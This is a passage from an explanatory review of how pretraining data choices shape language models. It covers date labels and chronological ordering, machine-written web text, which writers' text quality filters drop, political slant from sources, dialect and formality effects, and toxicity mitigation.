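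The nine yearly models showed the same trade-off as a recency weight. They beat the unlabelled model on answers that held for less than five years but did worse on longer-lasting answers. Labels balanced performance on both kinds of answer, and their advantage generally grew with model size. The advantage shrank when Dhingra and colleagues trained on articles going back to 2004, probably because a model of the same size had more facts to remember.

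Date labels help only if the model uses the date in a question, and models trained without them often don't. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, describe a model that correctly named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992, then gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. Moving the year from the end of a question to the start improved the scores of all six models they tested, by about 1–5%. Those models are now old, but an operator can easily put today's date at the start of every prompt.

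### Training in chronological order

Developers normally shuffle their documents, so a model may train on a page from 2024 just before one from 2016. Training in date order is another way to favour recent facts, since a model tends to retain best what it was trained on last.

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained two 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in random order. The two did about equally well on general tests. The researchers also wrote more than 7,000 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a team in a given year, most of them with four possible answers.

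The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy fell close to guessing for 2024, even though it had trained on text from that year. The newest facts had appeared in only a few crawls, far fewer than older facts. The ordered model scored 38.6% for 2024, compared with 32.4% for 2020. The two models aren't perfectly comparable because they covered different years, and the ordered one trained on an extra year of text that could include facts about 2024.

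Ordered training made the model forget some older facts, and attempts to prevent this didn't work well. Averaging the parameters of the yearly versions lowered the score for 2025 from 38.3% to 23.7%. Mixing text from 2020 into the last stage of training slightly improved answers about older years but worsened those about 2021–2025.

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, October 2026) explains why date labels and chronological order can work against each other. Zhao and Zhu trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on records of invented people, with 1,000 records per person spread over the years 2000 to 2024. Each person's birthday stayed the same, while their employer changed about ten times. The records for each person were in chronological order for some models and shuffled for others, with or without a date label such as "In 2010".

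The order doesn't change the total loss over the corpus, but it does change what helps the model at a given moment. The researchers measured the value of knowing the year within a window of consecutive records:

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

A document's year is worth the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about a fact, such as who a person's employer is. In a chronological window, all of a person's records might list the same bank as the employer. A model given the person's identity can then predict the bank without the year, so the uncertainty is 0 with or without it and the year is worth nothing. In a shuffled window, half of the records might list the bank and half a later employer. The uncertainty is then 1 bit without the year and 0 with it, so the year is worth 1 bit.

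In their data, the year was worth at most 0.01 bits per record in a chronological window and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one. Training in chronological order therefore does little to teach a model to use the label. Even with a label on every record, models trained chronologically forgot earlier employers and answered questions about past years badly, while models trained on shuffled records could answer for every period.

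However, chronological models needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu got most of both benefits by shuffling the older records and putting only those from 2021 to 2024 in order. The resulting model answered questions about both the past and the present well, and needed 16–44% fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one.

Unlike these records, real crawls repeat most facts far fewer than 1,000 times, and a crawl from 2024 includes many pages written years earlier. Training in crawl order therefore still mixes old and new claims, and the value of a date label probably lies somewhere between the two measurements.

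### Machine-written pages and the case for older text

Some developers may instead prefer text from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, because a person almost certainly wrote it. Thomas and colleagues ran an automatic detector over two of their corpora. The estimated probability that a page was machine-written was flat until the release and then rose sharply. The frequency of four phrases associated with chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Detectors make mistakes, but the timing of these increases is hard to explain unless chatbots wrote some of the pages.

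Quality filters may not detect the change. The average educational score in FineWeb-Edu stayed nearly constant over the years, so a developer who judged only by that score would miss it.

The main fear is that chatbots will spread errors. If they have learned the wrong year for the treaty, they can write hundreds of new pages that repeat it in different words, which deduplication would miss. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that many copies of one error do more damage than scattered mistakes. Rare facts and unusual styles could also become scarcer if each generation of models is trained on the output of the last.

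A rise in machine-written text doesn't prove that it has done harm. Developers also add such text deliberately, such as the synthetic textbooks used for SmolLM2, but they can choose and check what they add. In the closest evidence on web text, Fabre and colleagues took a model trained on crawls up to 2021 and ran the final stage of training on text from either 2021 or 2024. The 2024 text raised the average on general tests from 71.7% to 73.2%. This counts against the idea that recent crawls are already spoiled, at least after filtering. It doesn't show that the machine-written pages were harmless, because the 2024 crawl differed in many other ways and may have contained more pages that discuss the test questions. A better experiment would compare human and machine-written pages from the same year and on the same subjects, and test facts on which the two disagree.

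The harm from leaving out recent text is more certain. A model trained only on text from before December 2022 would now have no information about the past four years, and it would lack later corrections to older claims. Wikipedia's editors often take years to deal with citations of retracted papers, so a copy from late 2022 would contain many errors that they have since fixed.

General ability seems to suffer less. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, each trained only on text available by a given date between 2013 and 2024. They came close to unrestricted models of similar size on tests of common sense and language, though a gap remained on several tasks. A developer could train a model on older text and use a search tool for recent facts, but the search results would expose the model to machine-written pages again.

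A cutoff in 2022 also conflicts with a recency weight. With a five-year half-life, a page from late 2022 now counts 0.57 times as much as a new one, so the weight favours the pages the cutoff is meant to exclude. A developer who worries about machine-written text could apply the recency weight only to recent pages from publishers with known editors, although an editor's approval doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text.

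Anyone who uses a date cutoff should apply it to the earliest copy of each page. If deduplication has kept only the latest copies, the cutoff would discard both chatbot text and a human-written page from 2015 that was crawled again in 2024.

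## Whose writing is removed, and how the model's style and leanings change

Most ways of selecting documents remove some people's writing more often than other people's, even when the software isn't given authors' names. A date cutoff is an exception, since it drops pages regardless of who wrote them. Gururangan and colleagues found, for example, that quality scores for American school newspapers rose slightly with local wealth and education. Other researchers have looked for such patterns across the web, and have tested how the choice of text changes a model's political leanings, how well it handles dialects and how much abusive text it produces.

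### Occupations, organisations and countries

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected "about me" and "about us" pages from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and countries. It then took one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters over it, all copies of filters that developers had used for GPT-3, LLaMA and other models of the time. Six of the filters judge quality, and four detect whether a page is in English.

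Four of the quality filters were classifiers that differed only in their positive examples. The researchers tried keeping only the best-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, dropping only the worst-scoring tenth. If scores didn't depend on subject, every subject would have a rate of 10% in both tests:

| Positive examples | Subject kept most often | Subject dropped most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (GPT-3's recipe) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
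| Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repair services, 22% |

The positive examples explain much of this table, because Wikipedia covers science at length and seldom describes local cleaning firms. Occupations show the same pattern. GPT-3's recipe kept 38% of the pages from correspondents' sites and dropped 33% of those from home inspectors' sites.

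People in more prestigious occupations also got higher scores, but the link was weak. Across about 460 occupations and other social roles, survey ratings of prestige correlated at 0.17 to 0.23 with the average scores from five of the quality filters, so prestige accounted for about 3–5% of the variation in those averages. The calculation didn't adjust for subject, so part of the link may exist because journalists and scientists write about subjects that score well.

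Other results don't fit the simple criticism that filters favour writers with credentials. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to score higher than individuals because organisations can pay editors, but individuals scored higher. Keeping only the top tenth of pages under GPT-3's recipe retained 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to shops. Individuals still scored higher within most subjects under eight of the nine filters that give a graded score. National wealth made no clear difference. Three filters showed a weak link between scores and a country's economic output, but it disappeared when the researchers left out China.

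One language detector dropped English pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those linked to Northern Europe, although it dropped only about 5% of pages overall. Nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian sites dealt with equipment and production, a subject that tended to score badly, but all four detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any region after an adjustment for subject and length. Some of these pages repeated their text in Chinese or another local language, and others contained names of people, places and products that the software mistook for foreign text, neither of which affects the quality of the English.

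To avoid ranking authors, a developer may judge only the text, but this will still rank authors indirectly, mostly by what they write about.

### African American Language in open corpora

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by many, but not all, African Americans. It has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions ("He be driving"). *Data Caricatures* measures how much African American Language appears in 12 open corpora and how much of that text is authentic.

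The researchers identified candidate documents using a model trained on tweets to estimate how closely a text matches the language of different demographic groups. By this measure, between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in general-purpose corpora contained African American Language. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so selecting for educational value seems to have reduced it about thirtyfold.

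The developers of C4 used a much cruder filter, dropping every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or otherwise offensive terms. Judging by the published counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that software had identified as African American Language.

The software, however, made many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of the language in 45% of the texts the software had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those given 0.9 or above. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share is probably even lower than the estimates, unless the software also missed many genuine examples.

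The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts that did have these features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and some of the rest were social media posts in which companies imitated the language. About 12% of the documents the software picked out of C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics, which aren't typical of how people talk. The readers judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on which ones no more often than chance, so that figure is unreliable.

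Newer filters seem to work against African American Language too. Of 16 that the researchers tested on web pages from RedPajama-v2, 13 scored it lower on average than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. This result is uncertain because the test used documents that software had given at least a 0.8 probability of being African American Language, and the readers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. The documents were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, so part of the gap may come from how filters score short lists of names. Two of the three filters that favoured African American Language were trained with Wikipedia as a source of positive examples, so using prestigious writing this way doesn't always count against a dialect.

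### Exclusion, caricature and consent

Excluding people's writing harms them when a model understands them less well as a result. *Data Caricatures* raises this concern especially for medicine and law, where speakers of African American Language already get worse treatment.

Caricature comes from the text that stays in the corpus. Repeating the examples in C4 to make up for exclusion would also repeat the adverts and the machine-made imitations. Provenance can help because an advert's wording may not reveal that a marketing department wrote it, whereas the speakers in an archive of recorded interviews are known. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts from such an archive than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Finding better sources may therefore matter more than adjusting the filters.

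A model can also understand a dialect without writing in it. *Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. More training text in a dialect could help a model understand it, but could make the model write it worse if much of that text is imitation.

Removal can also benefit people who don't want their text used, as Lucy and colleagues acknowledge. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many people whose web text trains models never agreed to it and may not know about it. But a quality filter is a bad way to respect their wishes. GPT-3's filtering recipe, for example, was most likely to keep the pages of correspondents, who may have the strongest commercial reasons to object.

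Consent needs a rule separate from the one for quality, as in the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues chose its text by licence, then ran DCLM's classifier over the web pages with an extremely low threshold so that it removed only noise. However, an author who chose an open licence years ago may not have had AI training in mind.

### Political leaning

A comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia gives the clearest evidence that a source can change a model's political behaviour. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built matched sets of political text from 52,304 articles found in both encyclopaedias. They trained one copy of a model further on each set, then tested both copies in simulated debates with other models playing left- and right-leaning users. A panel of models recorded how often each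 copy accepted a user's argument.

After extra training on Wikipedia, an 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users'. When trained on Grokipedia instead, it accepted left-leaning users' arguments 1.2 points less often than right-leaning users'. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. The smaller model already favoured left-leaning users before the extra training, so Wikipedia didn't create its preference.

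A smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate, since one side may have the better argument on a given question. The extra training also used only political articles, which would probably have less effect as a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with news that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on up to several thousand of these articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so its answers probably shifted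 more than those of a model trained on a lot of Chinese would.

Giving edited news more weight can also favor state media, because state newspapers have editors too. A developer who counts newsroom editing as review would have to ask who controls the newsroom. In CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Giving official sites a low weight wouldn't be enough to solve this, because only 12% of the documents with shared passages came from known government or news sites. The problem can be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

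For ordinary pretraining, the evidence is mostly correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) sampled four open pretraining corpora and found 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers. But the corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model should match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The 0.88 correlation therefore can't show that a model's own data caused its opinions. The similarity between corpora also suggests that developers' different filtering methods have changed the political balance rather little.

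Later training may contribute more to a model's political slant than pretraining sources do, so a developer who reweights those sources to correct the slant may be addressing the smaller cause. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from three families before and after the stage that teaches them to follow instructions. All three moved left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale based on a 2022 American survey. The researchers conclude that this stage introduces the leaning or greatly strengthens it.

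### Dialect and formality

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes giving nine models further training on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal text. On a test of Québec French expressions, the models trained on formal text scored an average of 5.3 points higher than those trained on informal text, even though informal writing might seem more likely to teach a regional dialect.

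Informal text lowered the scores on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models, by 4.0% on average, but raised the scores on a matching test of standard French in all nine, by 5.0%. A developer who checked only standard French would have concluded that the informal text helped. Grammar scores barely changed with either kind of text.

Formal writing can therefore include a region's dialect, at least where the region produces plenty of formal writing. The result might differ for a dialect that people mostly speak, or write only to friends.

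Favouring formal text can make a model worse in other ways. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compares models each trained on one kind of web text. The news model did badly, while the opinion model came fourth. Adding opinion pieces to a mixture of instructions, information and descriptions also improved results considerably. Much of that opinion writing was presumably never edited, so weighting a corpus heavily towards newsrooms could reduce the share of useful text.

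These scores measure comprehension and general ability, not how formally a model writes. Keskar and colleagues' *CTRL* (2019), with its source codes, is still the most direct demonstration that the source affects the style of the output.

### Toxic output

In 2023 experiments, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering pretraining data for quality improved models' benchmark scores but also made them produce more toxic text. One likely reason is that the books in their corpus scored high on quality but also contained the most profanity and other toxic language. Removing text that a toxicity detector had flagged made the models' output less toxic but weakened their performance on new tasks.

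*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), an audit of filters, supports this. A quality filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only 6.5% of those that other filters had classified as harmful. A filter trained on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences and 30.7% of the harmful ones. Both filters removed harmful sentences at a lower rate than sentences overall.

Keeping some abusive text may even make a model easier to clean up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of abusive text from 4chan. They then tried several ways of reducing toxic output. One of them, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100:

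| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text produced more toxic output than the model trained without it, but after any of the treatments it was the less toxic of the two. The researchers attribute this to the model forming a more distinct internal representation of abuse when it sees more examples, which makes abuse easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. Weak steering reduced both models' accuracy in predicting ordinary text by about the same small amount, but strong steering reduced it considerably more in the 4chan model. The benefit from steering began to shrink when 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training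 data.

The models were small, and the experiment had no control that added 10% of some other text. It is still a good reason not to assume that removing the worst pages gives the best-behaved model. It also gives some support to labelling. When the researchers trained a model on C4 with a toxicity label on each text and then asked for non-toxic output, toxicity fell to between 19 and 22, but the labels helped very little on another set of prompts.

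### Remedies that outsiders can check

A quota fixes the share of each subject or region before the filter runs. In the *AboutMe* sample, news and media sites supplied 1.4% of all pages but 3.8% of those that GPT-3's recipe kept. If the filter had kept the highest-scoring tenth of pages within each subject, the share from news and media sites would have stayed at 1.4%. Because subject affected the scores more than the other factors did, quotas by subject would probably close much of the gap between occupations. *Olmo 3* already sets shares by topic, though its developers chose those shares for performance rather than fairness.

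Quotas by subject wouldn't fully help English pages from Asia, whose scores stayed low after the adjustment for subject. These pages would need a quota by region, but a site's region is often hard to establish. Country endings such as ".uk" located only about 10% of the sites, and reading the "about" pages raised this to 63%. With quotas by language, adding Uyghur text would also add state media, unless the developer weighted the sources within Uyghur too.

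*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, was filtered under a limit that readers can check. Its developers fitted some filter thresholds to each language separately, and ruled out any setting that would make a single filter remove more than 75% of the data in any language they tested. They also published average removal rates. Readers can use these rates to see whether the developers kept to the limit, but not whether the filters removed the right pages.

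Audits compare the removal rate for one group with the rate for everyone, such as 37% against 8% for C4's list of offensive words. Lucy and colleagues released their data and their copies of the filters, so other developers can run the same comparison. The comparison should cover the whole sequence of filters, because small differences compound. If each of three filters keeps 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, 73% of the first group's pages remain but only 51% of the second's.

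People also need to check removal rates. In *Data Caricatures*, the labeling software was wrong most often when it was most confident, and an audit based on its labels alone would have counted lists of rappers' names as African Americans' writing. Even a correct rate can be hard to interpret. *What Are They Filtering Out?* reports that women were the most affected group under every rule-based and classifier-based method it tested. Filters could produce that result by removing abuse aimed at women or by removing women's own accounts of abuse.

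Developers could also train classifiers on more varied positive examples by adding, for example, trade manuals, interviews with dialect speakers and English pages from Asian sites. In *AboutMe*, changing the positive examples was enough to move the top place from news to research. But neither *AboutMe* nor *Data Caricatures* tests whether a more varied set narrows the gaps or lowers benchmark scores. A few hundred interviews among the roughly 200,000 positive examples behind DCLM's classifier might hardly change its scores, so the developer would have to repeat the audit to check their effect.
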